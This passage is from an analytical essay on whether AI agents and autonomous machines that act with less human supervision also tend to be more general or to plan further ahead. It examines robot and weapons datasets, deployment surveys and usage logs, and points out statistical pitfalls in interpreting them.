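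Lee and colleagues' scale also can't separate autonomy from planning, because a robot moves from Level 2 to Level 3 when it can generate a plan. Anyone who used the levels to measure autonomy and the plans to measure planning horizon would find a correlation because of how the scale is defined.

The entry rules also affect the result here. Lee and colleagues counted only robots whose instruments enter the body, so they left out robotic radiation therapy and focused ultrasound. Some of these machines are both narrow and highly automated. *Surgery 4.0*, an article from August 2026, describes radiosurgery robots that deliver a planned dose to a target in the brain while a clinician only supervises. Including such machines would probably have strengthened the negative relation.

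*Surgery 4.0* also puts robotic bone milling at level 4, one level higher than Lee and colleagues graded a bone-milling robot. They disagree over how much credit a robot deserves for carrying out a surgeon-approved plan. Using the higher grade would change the count of highly autonomous robots from zero to at least one, but would hardly affect a rank correlation, since the bone-milling robot is at the top either way. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*, a review from January 2026, still relies on the 2024 figures of 86% at level 1 and 6% at level 3.

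### Weapons

Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017) compiled a larger sample at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), described in *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. It covers 381 military systems from 12 countries, of which 175 are armed, 195 are unarmed and 11 are unclear. Developers had finished only 225 of them, so the dataset is not limited to deployed systems.

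The SIPRI dataset gives no overall autonomy grade. Boulanin and Verbruggen argue that autonomy belongs to particular functions, since an aircraft may navigate alone while a person decides what it attacks. They therefore recorded which functions each system could perform autonomously. Of the 336 systems that can move, 277 can direct some of their own movement. At least 154 automate some part of targeting:

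- In 50 of these, the software only helps an operator, who makes the decision to attack.
- Another 49 can attack without an operator's direct involvement.
- A further 31 help an operator, but public sources don't show whether they can also attack alone.

So counting every system with automated targeting as an autonomous weapon would roughly triple the number that can actually attack without direct human involvement.

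Most of those 49 protect ships, vehicles or bases from incoming projectiles. The Phalanx gun, for example, defends ships. Its control system checks whether an object is approaching, is on a path to the ship and is moving at a speed within set limits. In automatic mode, it then fires unless a supervisor stops it. The supervisor's role resembles that of an L5 user, who can watch and press an off-switch. Militaries use this mode when a person would respond too slowly to stop an attack, which is the human bottleneck that Gwern describes.

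Loitering weapons, which circle over an area until they find something to strike, have a much longer horizon by running time. The Israeli Harpy NG can stay in the air for nine hours. It is one of only four operational loitering weapons in the dataset that could find and attack targets entirely alone after launch, although people still set the area, flying time and category of target in advance. The Phalanx is also narrow and can also attack without approval, but it acts within seconds. The Harpy NG's long flight doesn't imply elaborate planning, because much of it consists of repeating the same search, as the server monitor repeats its check.

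The Harop, a related weapon, has a fully autonomous mode and a mode in which an operator can call off the attack until a few seconds before impact. The autonomous mode seems to be only for attacking air defences, where the weapon homes in on radar emissions. For targets such as armoured vehicles, operators prefer to supervise. The weapon therefore gets the most autonomy on its narrowest task, where targets are easiest to recognise, which fits the idea that people grant autonomy where they can predict the result.

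Deployed weapons may be less autonomous than their developers could have made them, because policy matters as well as technical ability. Germany, the UK and the United States all began developing loitering weapons with a fully autonomous mode but cancelled them, partly because of controversy over autonomous targeting. The US Air Force reportedly didn't want a weapon that it couldn't control at all times.

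A separate dataset by the researcher Heather Roff comes closer to recording planning. Conn (2016), in *The Problem of Defining Autonomous Weapons*, reports that Roff coded 284 deployed systems from the five largest arms exporters on about 20 variables. Slides by Roff and Moyes (2017), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons, Artificial Intelligence and Meaningful Human Control*, give a count of 256 and show how she combined the variables into three indices, each with a maximum of 1:

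- Self-mobility covers movement, navigation, homing and persistence.
- Self-direction covers finding, identifying and ranking targets.
- Self-determination covers the decision to attack, automatic communication, setting goals and planning, changing goals, and learning.

Most "smart" weapons in the dataset score high on self-mobility and self-direction, but few if any have the abilities in the self-determination index. Systems that can move and find targets alone therefore rarely set goals or plan. But the indices are poorly suited to comparing autonomy with planning horizon. One index includes both planning and the decision to attack, which is the variable closest to autonomy in the sense of the user's role. Persistence, the variable closest to running time, is in a different index. Comparing the individual variables would work better. Most are coded only as present or absent, so they could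 show whether two abilities occur together but not how much of each a weapon has.

Both datasets are now old. GIGA (2026), from a research institute in Hamburg, describes autonomous weapons in use in Ukraine, Gaza and Sudan, so the SIPRI counts can't represent today's arsenals. The later *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue* (2023) covers 24 loitering weapons worldwide. It warns that public sources are vague and sometimes contradictory about autonomy, and that a weapon may have an autonomous feature that its owner never uses. The AI Agent Index has the same weaknesses, but military secrecy also limits the data on weapons.

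### Do these machines belong in the sample?

One could object that a Phalanx gun or a bone-milling robot is not an agent in the sense that matters for arguments about AI risk, because its designers fixed its goal and it acts over a short period. Boulanin and Verbruggen lend this some support by noting a debate over whether automated targeting should be called "autonomous", since the software only compares sensor data with stored templates and can't learn new types of target once in use.

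The objection is strong against the Phalanx but weaker against Waymo. Each passenger gives the car a new destination, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate its goals as at least as complex as those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A short horizon is also a weak reason to exclude Waymo, because the median turn in Anthropic's Claude Code data lasts about 45 seconds, much less than a typical taxi ride, and nobody proposes to remove Claude Code from lists of agents.

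Computer science definitions disagree about whether narrow autonomous systems count as agents. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel compare seven. Russell and Norvig's, from 1995, counts anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it, which includes the Phalanx. Shavit and colleagues (2023) require progress towards goals over an extended period, through behaviour that nobody specified in advance. That probably excludes the Phalanx but arguably includes Waymo. Masterman and colleagues (2024) require a language model, which excludes the Phalanx whatever its goals or horizon. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's own description of an agent refers to action "across multiple domains". AlphaGo doesn't meet that description, but they still profile it as an "AI agent or proto-agent".

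The main reply to the objection is that it settles in advance whether autonomous systems also tend to be general and to plan far ahead. If we count a system as an agent only when it has both of these properties, then every autonomous agent will have all three, whatever engineers build. That result would follow from how we use the word "agent" and would not be evidence about the systems.

But counting every autonomous machine causes the opposite problem. Boulanin and Verbruggen illustrate the simplest kind of control system with a landmine, which detonates if the weight on it falls between two values. Landmines need no supervision, have one function and exist in great numbers. Suppose ten software agents show a perfect correlation between autonomy and generality. If we add five identical machines that are more autonomous and less general than any of the ten, 45 pairs have the same order on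 both measures, 50 have opposite orders and ten tie, so Kendall's coefficient falls from 1 to −0.05. With 20 such machines it is −0.36. The result therefore depends heavily on how many simple devices we include.

A fairer rule would select systems by something other than autonomy, generality or planning horizon, such as whether they use a language model. That rule would exclude landmines and the Phalanx because of how they work, and keep Devin, Harvey and Sierra, which the general-purpose rule excludes because of their scope. It would still narrow the range of generality, since language models are broad, but it would not determine in advance whether the more autonomous products are also the more general ones.

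The right sample also depends on the claim. To test whether any system able to act without supervision must also be general, the sample has to include Waymo, because one clear counterexample would refute the claim. A test of the narrower claim that companies will give their most general language-model agents the most autonomy can leave out Waymo, but it still needs to include the legal, programming and customer-service agents that compete for the same models and customers.

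## What do surveys of organisations that run agents show?

Surveys come closer to a fair sample than the AI Agent Index because they cover whatever agents organisations run, including internal systems and the narrow products that the Index leaves out. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) found that most deployed agents take few steps before a person intervenes, and that most teams have people check the output. Most of the teams interviewed also fix the agent's workflow in advance. But the paper doesn't show how often these features occur in the same agent, so we can't use it to test whether they vary together.

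### Who answered

Pan and colleagues collected their data between April and November 2025. They interviewed 20 teams whose agents served real users, 14 in full production and six in pilots. They also received 306 valid responses to an online questionnaire, which they advertised at events about AI agents, on a Berkeley online course and through professional networks.

The main results use only 86 of the 306 responses, from people who said their agent was in production or in a pilot. Of the 220 respondents excluded, 195 didn't say what stage their system had reached, and 25 gave another stage.

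Nearly every question was optional, so fewer people answered each one than took the survey. Sixty people with deployed agents answered the question about steps, but only 31 answered the one about checking, which was in an optional second part. Respondents who worked on several systems had to choose one to answer about, either the one they knew best or the one closest to production with the most users.

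### Steps, workflows, scope and checking

Pan and colleagues asked how many steps or cycles a system can execute before it needs input from its user. Of the 60 who answered, 47% chose "four or fewer", and 68% gave a limit of ten or fewer. The other 32% allow tens of steps or more. Step counts are higher when prototypes and research systems are included. In interviews, teams said they limit steps because problems are complex, the agent's planning is unpredictable and users won't wait indefinitely.

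The number of steps an agent takes without human intervention measures its autonomy as well as its planning horizon. A low count also doesn't mean that the task is small. Some practitioners said that an agent that takes five minutes is still more than ten times faster than giving the task to a colleague. Part of that difference may be time spent waiting for the colleague to be free, but an agent could plausibly do an hour of human work in fewer than ten steps.

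Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams use structured workflows, in which the developers set the sequence of tasks and the agent completes each one. One insurance agent always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. Only one team lets its agent explore without constraints, and only in a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes can't affect live systems. Fixed workflows can still be long, and some have more than 20 subtasks.

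The evidence on task scope is much weaker. Pan and colleagues report agents in 26 domains, which shows how varied the sample is but not how general any one agent is. They asked respondents for keywords describing the problem's domain, then gave each system one or more labels. The technology label applied to 48% of systems, finance and banking to 44%, and corporate services to 42%. A system with two of these labels could still do only one task, such as checking a bank's software for errors.

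The interviews show scope more clearly. Most of the 20 agents do one kind of work, such as processing insurance claims, speeding up database queries or exploring chemical data. A few are broader, including one that assists with software development from start to finish and one that helps both cloud engineers and business staff. None is described as a general-purpose assistant.

Of 31 respondents, 23 (74%) use human evaluation and 16 (52%) use an AI model to judge outputs, with many using both. The paper's abstract describes the 74% as depending "primarily" on human evaluation, but respondents reported only which methods they used. The human methods listed included expert review and red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail. A team that red-teamed its agent before launch and then let it run unsupervised could therefore count towards the 74%.

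The interviews provide clearer examples of supervision during use. One agent diagnoses faults in computer systems and recommends a fix, which engineers then carry out. Six teams give their agents read-only access to data, so that a person has to make any change.

### Two majorities don't make a correlation

These results don't show that taking few steps and being closely supervised go together, even though each is common. The table shows why, using 100 imaginary deployments with the same totals as the survey, in which 68 take at most ten steps and 74 have human checking.

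| | Human checking | No human checking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most ten steps | 50 | 18 | 68 |
| More than ten steps | 24 | 8 | 32 |
| Total | 74 | 26 | 100 |

People check 50 of the 68 agents that take few steps (74%) and 24 of the 32 that take more (75%). The correlation between number of steps and human checking is therefore practically zero, even though half of all the agents both take few steps and have people checking them.

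The same totals also fit very different tables. If people checked all 68 agents with few steps and only six of the others, the correlation (the phi coefficient, which is Pearson's correlation for two yes-or-no properties) would be 0.86. If they checked all 32 agents with more steps and only 42 of those with few, it would be −0.41. The published percentages don't show which table is closest to the truth.

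Finding a third feature in most deployments wouldn't show that the features are linked either. If 80% of deployments also had fixed workflows, as among the interviewed teams, and all three features were independent, about 40% of deployments would have all three. That is more than twice the share of any other combination, so an observer could easily mistake independent features for linked ones.

Pan and colleagues could fill in the real table from their data, but at most 31 respondents answered both questions. With so few, an observed correlation of zero would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.35 to 0.35.

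Another of their questions would measure autonomy better. They asked whether the user acts as an operator, an approver, an observer or an "optimizer" who steps in to correct the system, and had respondents rank the roles that applied. Three of these names also appear on Feng and colleagues' scale. This question and the one about steps were both in the main part of the questionnaire, so a comparison might cover up to 60 agents, but the paper gives no results for the question about roles. They also didn't ask how many kinds of task an agent handles, so generality would still need separate grading.

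### What the interviews suggest about co-variation

In five of the 20 interview cases, including agents for human resources, biomedical research and data analysis, Pan and colleagues found that errors became more common as tasks grew more complex, which often led the teams to add human verification. If this is typical, agents with the most complex tasks get the least freedom, the opposite of what the package view predicts.

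The one agent that explores freely also has a narrow job. It moves programs to new versions of Spark, a system for processing large amounts of data, and automated tests check its work before it reaches a live system. Like Waymo's cars, it combines high autonomy with narrow scope. Its autonomy may depend more on how easily its work can be checked than on its narrow scope. Developers can run a migrated program to see whether it works, whereas a mistake by an AI agent handling insurance may emerge only when a claim fails months later.

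Pan and colleagues also found that deployed agents take fewer steps and more often have human checking than agents in their full sample, which includes prototypes. As with the Index's three product types, this difference between groups is weak evidence that the two features go together in individual agents.

### Practitioners in 2026

The OECD's *Agentic AI in organisations* draws on interviews with practitioners and appeared in September 2026, almost a year after Pan and colleagues finished collecting data. *Putting agentic AI systems to work* (Rendtorff-Smith and Harayama, 2026) reports that none of the 25 participating organisations said they had deployed agentic AI with unrestricted autonomy. Many let agents work alone up to set checkpoints, where a person must review or approve the work. The organisations mostly deploy agents where tasks are structured, people can validate the results,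 and the harm from mistakes is limited or reversible.

*OECD, 25개 조직 인터뷰로 본 에이전틱 AI 도입 현황* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the study, reports that the researchers approached 74 organisations and 25 took part, nine of them Japanese. Four of the 25 don't deploy agents under the study's classification: two are developers only, one is a regulator and one is an industry association. The finding about unrestricted autonomy therefore rests on about 21 deployers.

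"Unrestricted" is also a very demanding category. A company that lets an agent work for days without approval but forbids it to make payments could truthfully answer that the agent's autonomy is restricted. The absence of unrestricted agents does not show how the others are spread from L1 to L4, or even whether some reach L5 within fixed limits.

According to Park, organisations commonly define the agent's scope in advance and require approval for irreversible actions such as making payments and deleting data. In customer support, some agents find the relevant documents and draft a reply, which an employee edits and sends. An agent can therefore have different levels of autonomy for different actions within one job. A single grade for the whole agent would hide this, and so would a count of the steps before a person intervenes, if the first irreversible action comes late.

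### Letting agents act without approval

The technology news site VentureBeat has the most direct recent figures on human approval. In *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, Plumb (2026) reports that 56% of respondents at organisations with autonomous agents said their organisation either lets agents make some changes to live systems without human review, based on automated tests alone, or is building towards this within a year. The figure for July was 75%.

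Of the August survey's 140 respondents, 16% work at organisations that don't deploy autonomous agents, which leaves about 118. Even with a random sample of that size, the 56% would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points. If July's sample was similar in size, chance alone would still not usually produce a fall of 19 points.

However, the respondents were self-selected VentureBeat readers and panel members, and different people answered each month. Final decision-makers on buying AI made up 53% of the August sample and 44% of July's. Plumb points out that the share also fell among these decision-makers, from 88% to 61%, so having more of them in August can't explain the change. The samples may still differ in other ways. Use of OpenAI's own evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59% in the same month, probably because different kinds of company answered, rather than because so many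 adopted the tools within weeks.

The 56% also combines the 32% that already allow unreviewed changes, and only for specific low-risk agents or changes, with the 24% that are building towards it. If 32% had also allowed them in July, the entire fall would have come from changes in plans, with no agent losing any autonomy. The share expecting to keep human review for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%, but this also measures expectations rather than current practice.

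In the August survey, 61% of organisations that test agents and other AI features before release had seen at least one pass the tests and then cause a failure that affected customers in the past year. This suggests a reason for caution. Automated tests would replace the human reviewer, so a company that has seen them miss such a failure has good reason to keep the reviewer.

These results don't show whether autonomy goes with generality or planning horizon. A company that lets one agent correct spelling on its website without review gives the same answer as one that lets agents rewrite its payment system. Because the question mentions low-risk agents and changes, the result also doesn't show that companies prefer to give autonomy to narrow agents.

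### Answers about companies, not agents

Larger surveys have a similar problem with the unit of analysis. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* covers a 2026 survey by the consultancy McKinsey with 1,719 responses from 97 countries. Of the respondents, 12% report scaling up agents in IT, 11% in knowledge management and 10% in software engineering. A company that uses agents in all three would give the same answers whether it had one general agent or three narrow ones.

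The OECD also collects reports from AI organisations under the Hiroshima AI Process, a voluntary G7 code. *Governing agentic AI* (Russo and Choi, 2026) finds that 26 of the 31 reporting organisations build or deploy agents. The organisations are easier to compare because they answer a common set of questions, but one may describe a handful of research agents while another covers agentic features in thousands of product releases. Correlating their answers would show whether organisations that allow more autonomy also have broader portfolios, but not whether their more autonomous agents are broader.

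### Who chooses to answer

Pan and colleagues acknowledge that participation depended on company policies and that their survey probably over-represents people from their own professional networks. They also set out to study successful deployments, so teams that abandoned an agent because it made too many mistakes are mostly missing from the main results.

This can create a correlation, just as a catalogue's entry rules can. Suppose companies try 100 agents, 25 for each combination of broad or narrow and closely supervised or unsupervised, so that autonomy and generality are uncorrelated. All 25 broad, unsupervised agents fail, and the rest survive. Among the 75 survivors, every unsupervised agent is narrow, and autonomy and generality have a correlation of −0.50. A survey of the survivors would describe deployed agents accurately, but it would be wrong to conclude from it that developers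 preferred to give autonomy to narrow agents, since they tried every combination equally often.

Real failures are unlikely to be this regular, but the interviews make the general pattern plausible. Pan and colleagues conclude that teams get unreliable agents into production by restricting the agents' autonomy and environment, so teams that didn't do this may have been less likely to reach production.

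### What respondents call an agent

Pan and colleagues let respondents count any system they would call an agent, an assistant or "agentic". One of the 20 interviewed teams makes a tool that completes code and corrects syntax errors. Feng and colleagues use code completion as an example of L1, so the tool might not have met the 2025 Index's minimum of L2. Including such tools helps in measuring a correlation because it widens the range of autonomy. It also means that "68% of deployed agents" and "30 agents in the Index" refer to different kinds of system.

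The OECD's definitions would make autonomy, long horizons and varied conditions go together in any comparison of "AI agents" with "agentic AI". *What agentic AI is and does*, from the OECD's AI policy site, defines an AI agent as a system that has some autonomy and pursues specific goals. Agentic AI generally means several coordinated agents, which can pursue complex objectives over extended periods in more open-ended environments, with minimal human supervision.

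The systems described in the interviews don't fit the definition very well. Organisations called them agentic AI but kept them to structured tasks with human checkpoints, so a respondent's use of the word "agentic" is poor evidence that a system runs with minimal supervision.

### Plans and sponsors

Unlike some surveys, a study by MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group separates plans from current activity. iAfrica reports that the study found 35% of companies already exploring agentic AI and another 44% planning to deploy it soon. The 35% includes companies that were only exploring, so it isn't a deployment rate. Neither figure measures how much autonomy any agent has.

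Many business surveys also have sponsors with products to sell. Harvard Business Review Analytic Services' *Bringing Agentic AI to the Heart of the Enterprise* is a sponsored report distributed by the automation company Workato. Only 6% of its respondents said their organisation fully trusts agentic AI to handle core processes autonomously from end to end. The foreword presents this figure as a "trust gap" that better AI models alone can't close, which is a useful message for a company whose software connects and controls agents. A sponsor that sold the agents themselves might prefer to show that other organisations already trust them.

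Full trust with core processes (this 6%) is a much stronger commitment than permission for some low-risk changes (VentureBeat's 32%). Almost anyone who agreed to the first would agree to the second, so the first figure would be lower even if companies paid no attention to how general an agent was. The difference does not by itself show that companies withdraw autonomy as tasks get broader.

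## What do records of actual use show?

Companies that provide agents log what users ask for, how long the agent works and when a person steps in. Unlike a catalogue entry, these logs can show whether a product that can run at L4 is mostly used at L2. Anthropic, Perplexity and OpenAI have published analyses of their own logs, and a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute has studied downloads of tools that work with agents from many providers.

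### How Anthropic scored autonomy

Anthropic's February 2026 study of autonomy used two kinds of record. The first is traffic on its public API, which other companies use to build Claude into their own products. This traffic covers thousands of customers, but Anthropic can't reliably link one request to the next, so the researchers analysed a random sample of 998,481 single tool calls. The second is Claude Code sessions, which the researchers could follow from start to finish, but people use that product overwhelmingly for programming.

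Claude read each API tool call in context and scored it from 1 to 10 for both risk and autonomy. A low autonomy score means that the agent seemed to be following explicit instructions, and a high score that it seemed to be operating independently. The researchers set no criteria for the individual numbers, so a score means little except in comparison with other scores. They then grouped similar calls into clusters and averaged the scores.

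Many of the most autonomous clusters are small routine jobs. Automated health checks on computer systems average 8.0 for autonomy, sending meeting reminders 7.6, and watching an inbox for urgent messages 7.5. The health checks are a real counterpart to the server monitor imagined earlier. But other small jobs, such as restaurant reservations and minor code changes, are typical of clusters that score 3 or 4.

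These clusters can't be used to study generality. A cluster contains similar actions by definition, so it looks narrow even if the agents behind it could do almost anything.

### Approval, interruption and experience

People give Claude Code more freedom as they get used to it. Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions auto-approve all the agent's actions in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure is over 40%. Newer and more experienced users have the same product, so its capabilities alone can't explain the difference. It may partly be because newcomers haven't yet changed the default setting, which requires approval for each action.

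Selection could also explain some of the difference. The comparison covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study appeared five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. People who use an agent that heavily may have trusted it more from the start.

Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. Anthropic explains that someone who approves every action in advance rarely needs to interrupt. On Feng and colleagues' scale, experienced users are moving from approver towards observer, but they are not fully observers because they still interrupt, most often to supply missing context or correct the agent.

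### Do people supervise complex tasks less?

The study measures each task's complexity but not its planning horizon. On the API, 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, had some human involvement, compared with 67% for highly complex tasks, such as writing a compiler. Autonomy therefore rose with complexity. Anthropic offers two explanations. One is that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, which matches the prediction drawn from Gwern's argument. The other is that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users.

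The Claude Code data seem to show the opposite. On the most complex tasks, the agent asks for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and users also interrupt it more. Some teams interviewed by Pan and colleagues also added human checks as tasks grew more complex.

The two results may be compatible. Complex work probably takes longer, which leaves more time for questions. If an agent works four times as long and asks twice as many questions, it asks half as many questions per minute.

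Claude's scoring errors could account for part of the gap between 87% and 67%. The researchers checked its classifications and found that it was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement, but that it sometimes reported involvement where there was none. In Anthropic's example, a transcript includes a user's message only because the agent is moderating it. Moderating a message is a fairly simple task, so such errors may be more common among simple tasks and exaggerate the gap. They would have to account for 20 of the 87 percentage points to explain the whole gap, which seems unlikely.

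### What the Economic Index adds

Anthropic also publishes the Economic Index, a series of reports on what people use Claude for. The January edition, *Economic primitives* (2026), introduced measures of the autonomy people give Claude, the complexity of the task, the skills involved, the purpose and whether Claude succeeded. These include an estimate of how long a person would need for the task. The researchers obtained these measures by asking Claude set questions about anonymised transcripts from November 2025. The March edition, *Learning curves* (2026), builds on the same framework with a sample from 5 to 12 February.

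The main finding about human time in *Economic primitives* is that Claude succeeds less often on tasks that would take a person longer, much as in METR's tests. This doesn't show whether Claude works more or less autonomously on longer tasks. Users have reason to supervise long tasks more closely because Claude fails at them more often, but also to supervise them less because approving many steps is burdensome.

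Even a strong correlation between the two ratings would need careful interpretation, because Claude produces both from the same transcript. If a transcript has one user message followed by 40 agent actions, Claude might take its length as a sign both of high autonomy and that a person would need a long time to do the task. Researchers could check this by having people estimate the time from the request alone.

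Comparing Anthropic's two channels avoids this problem, though it provides no information about time. On the Claude.ai website, people worked with the model in 52% of conversations (learning from it, revising with it or asking for feedback) and delegated the task in 45%. Delegation dominates on the API. API use is also narrower, since the ten most common tasks make up 32% of traffic, compared with 24% on the website.

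This is weak evidence that autonomy and generality do not go together, because general agents can also produce a concentrated channel. A thousand general agents that were all used only to fix bugs would look just as concentrated.

### Tools for reading and tools for acting

In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) studied agents through their tools. He collected 177,436 tools published between November 2024 and February 2026 for use through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. Developers published these tools in 19,388 bundles called MCP servers.

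He used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sort the tools by function and by generality. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file or sending a payment. A tool is narrow if it works in a constrained environment, such as one company's database, and general-purpose if it gives access to an unconstrained one, such as the web or a whole computer.

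Action tools make up 36% of published tools but about 65% of downloads. Stein reports that 94% of general-purpose downloads involve action, and that 95% of downloaded perception tools are narrow. If the 94% refers to the same downloads as his other totals, we can calculate the full breakdown of downloads by tool type and generality.

| Share of downloads | Action | Perception or reasoning | Total |
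|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose | 42.7% | 2.7% | 45.4% |
| Narrow | 22.1% | 32.5% | 54.6% |
| Total | 64.8% | 35.2% | 100% |

About 40% of narrow downloads involve action, compared with 94% of general-purpose ones. The phi coefficient is 0.56, which indicates a fairly strong link between breadth and the ability to act.

However, much of the link may come from how the categories are defined. The standard examples of general-purpose tools are browser control, computer control and running code, which are also standard examples of action. The generality label is also less reliable than the label that separates perception, reasoning and action. Six human experts agreed with Claude's generality label 72% of the time (kappa 0.3), compared with 81% (kappa 0.7) for the other label.

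The power to act is also different from autonomy, which Stein says depends on how people configure an agent, not on its tools.

A tool's scope also doesn't determine how general the agent is. An agent connected to 20 narrow tools, for email, calendars, payments and so on, would handle a wider range of tasks than an agent with only a browser restricted to a single site. To grade generality, a researcher would need to know which tools people install together, and public download counts don't show this.

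Software dominates in all these records, but its share depends on what the researchers counted. It accounts for nearly half of tool calls on Anthropic's API, 67% of the tools in Stein's collection and 90% of MCP server downloads. Each of these measures can overstate software's share of tasks. If a programming task takes 20 tool calls and any other task takes five, programming could make up half of all calls but only one in five tasks. Downloads can overstate it because they count installations, which programmers do often and users of ready-made chat connectors never do. On Smithery, a registry that counts uses, Stein found that IT tools accounted for 80% of them.

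### What people do with a highly autonomous browser

*The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025) examined what people delegated between July and October 2025 to Perplexity's Comet, the browser agent that Staufer and colleagues graded L4–L5. The study classified every request to the agent from a random sample of 100,000 users into 90 tasks.

Ten of the 90 tasks account for 55% of requests. The most common are help with course exercises (9%), summarising research information (7%), creating and editing documents (7%), searching for products (6%) and searching for research information (6%). Three of these five only find or summarise information, which a chatbot with web search could also do. People therefore use much less of Comet's freedom to act than one might expect from its L4–L5 grade.

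The range is still wide for a single product, and includes email, shopping, social media, travel and job applications. Each user's range is probably narrower. Yang and colleagues found that people tend to stay within one topic in the short term, so some of Comet's breadth comes from combining users with different needs, such as students who want help with coursework and shoppers.

### The same request to two products

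Perplexity also offers Search, a chat-style search product, and Computer, a general agent launched in February 2026. *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (2026), by researchers from Harvard and Perplexity, compares 10,000 pairs of sessions in which the same person sent a nearly identical first request to both. Computer worked for an average of 26 minutes per session, compared with 33 seconds for Search.

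In a separate comparison of 5,000 people's requests to each product, those sent to Computer were also broader. They drew on an average of 2.40 fields of knowledge, compared with 1.74 for Search, and 51% needed three or more, compared with 17% for Search. Computer users also strayed further from their main occupation, by an average of nine percentage points. Here the more autonomous product has the wider scope and the longer running time, as the package view predicts.

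But these are only two products, and Perplexity designed Computer to be both more autonomous and more broadly connected. The comparison shows that one company built and sold a product with both traits, but not how often other companies do.

The matched sessions also show that running time can mislead as a measure of planning horizon. Each pair begins with essentially the same request, so a person would need about the same time for the task in both. Yet running time differs by a factor of nearly 50, because Search answers and leaves the rest to its user, while Computer keeps working on the task.

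According to Jeremy Yang's summary of the study, Computer pauses for the user in 38% of sessions and Search in 0.8%. Search looks more autonomous by this measure, but only because it does so little that it rarely needs the user's input. Users stop the two products about equally often, in 3.7% of Computer sessions and 3.4% of Search sessions, even though Computer runs for much longer.

### Seventy-one hours of work in a day

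OpenAI's records come closer to measuring horizon by human working time. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) used a model to estimate how long an experienced person would need for requests sent to Codex. In May 2026, about 70% of users in the sample had sent at least one request estimated to take a person an hour or more, and about 26% had sent at least one estimated to take eight hours or more. The sample covers personal accounts whose owners let OpenAI train on their data.

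These figures describe each user's most demanding request, not a typical one. Someone who sends 200 requests a month has many more chances to pass the eight-hour mark than someone who sends five. The estimates also come from the text of the request, so they measure what the user asked for, whether or not Codex completed it.

Johnston and colleagues also measured running time. On 11 June, the median OpenAI employee had Codex working for 2.5 hours. At the 99th percentile, the total was about 71 hours, which is possible in one day only because the researchers added up the hours of agents working at the same time. Three agents running around the clock would total 72 hours without any of them following a plan longer than a day. The plans could be far shorter, since each agent may have worked through dozens of separate requests.

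About 29% of users inside OpenAI had five or more agents working at once at some point in the week. Around two-thirds of outside users never had even two. OpenAI's employees also use Codex for a wider range of work, including recruiting, sales and research, while outside use is more concentrated in software. Long running times and broad scope therefore go together when we compare the two groups.

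Everyone in that comparison has the same product, so the difference must come from the users and their circumstances. OpenAI's staff have no usage limits, and the company ran training sessions to spread the tool to every department. The breadth is also that of the whole workforce. If a recruiter uses Codex only for recruiting and an engineer uses it only for code, the company's use looks general even though neither gives the agent a wide range of tasks.

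### When sessions and products disagree

Records of use contain sessions, users and products. A relation at one of these levels need not hold at another, as with individual agents and types of agent in the 2025 Index. Here is an invented example with three products, each with three sessions. Autonomy is on a scale from 1 to 5, and task length is the time a person would need to do the task.

| Product | Autonomy in each session | Task length in each session (minutes) | Average autonomy | Average length (minutes) |
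|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming agent | 1, 2, 3 | 60, 120, 180 | 2 | 120 |
| Research agent | 2, 3, 4 | 30, 45, 90 | 3 | 55 |
| Customer-service agent | 3, 4, 5 | 5, 10, 15 | 4 | 10 |

Within every product, users give the agent more autonomy on longer tasks, and Kendall's coefficient is +1. Across the products' averages, the coefficient is −1, because the customer-service agent works almost alone on very short tasks while programmers closely supervise long ones. If we compare all nine sessions regardless of product, the longer task has more autonomy in 12 pairs and less in 19, and five pairs are tied, so the coefficient is −0.19.

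Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. All three coefficients are correct. The +1 describes how people treat a given product as tasks get longer, and the −1 describes which products get the most autonomy. The −0.19 depends heavily on how many sessions come from each product, and would be positive if nearly all sessions came from the programming agent. Software makes up a large part of every real dataset discussed here.

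The same problem affects the API figures of 87% and 67%, which pool thousands of customers. Suppose there are only two kinds of customer, one with a person involved in 90% of tool calls and the other in 60%, whatever the task. If the first kind makes 90% of the calls for simple tasks and 23% of those for complex ones, human involvement averages 87% for simple tasks and 67% for complex ones. This matches the published figures even though no customer supervises complex tasks less than simple ones.

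To rule this out, researchers would have to compare simple and complex tasks within each customer or user, which requires many sessions from each. A later Anthropic study of Claude Code covers about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people, an average of 1.7 each, which is too few to compare most people's long tasks with their own short ones.

### Which level do the safety arguments need?

One common worry is that an agent will make a mistake early in a long job and build on it for hours before anyone looks. Assessing this risk requires data on individual sessions, because an average for the product would hide whether the long, complex runs are also the ones that nobody watches. Anthropic's finding that complex runs had less human involvement is relevant even if differences between customers account for the whole gap.

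Gwern's argument is about competition, so testing it requires comparing companies or products. If he is right, products that keep a person in the loop should lose customers to products that don't, and lose them faster where tasks have many steps. Experienced Claude Code users use automatic approval more, which fits his account of why oversight is burdensome but doesn't show that the market rewards companies for removing oversight.

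Aguirre's proposal depends on whether a single system has high autonomy, generality and intelligence at once. Individual sessions can't establish this, because most contain only one task and so can't show generality. A researcher would need to collect all the sessions of one product, in one configuration, and count the kinds of task it handles without supervision. Averages across those sessions wouldn't be enough, because a product can be general and sometimes autonomous without being both at once. For example, it might draft contracts, book travel and run code with a person approving everything, and act alone only when it sorts email.

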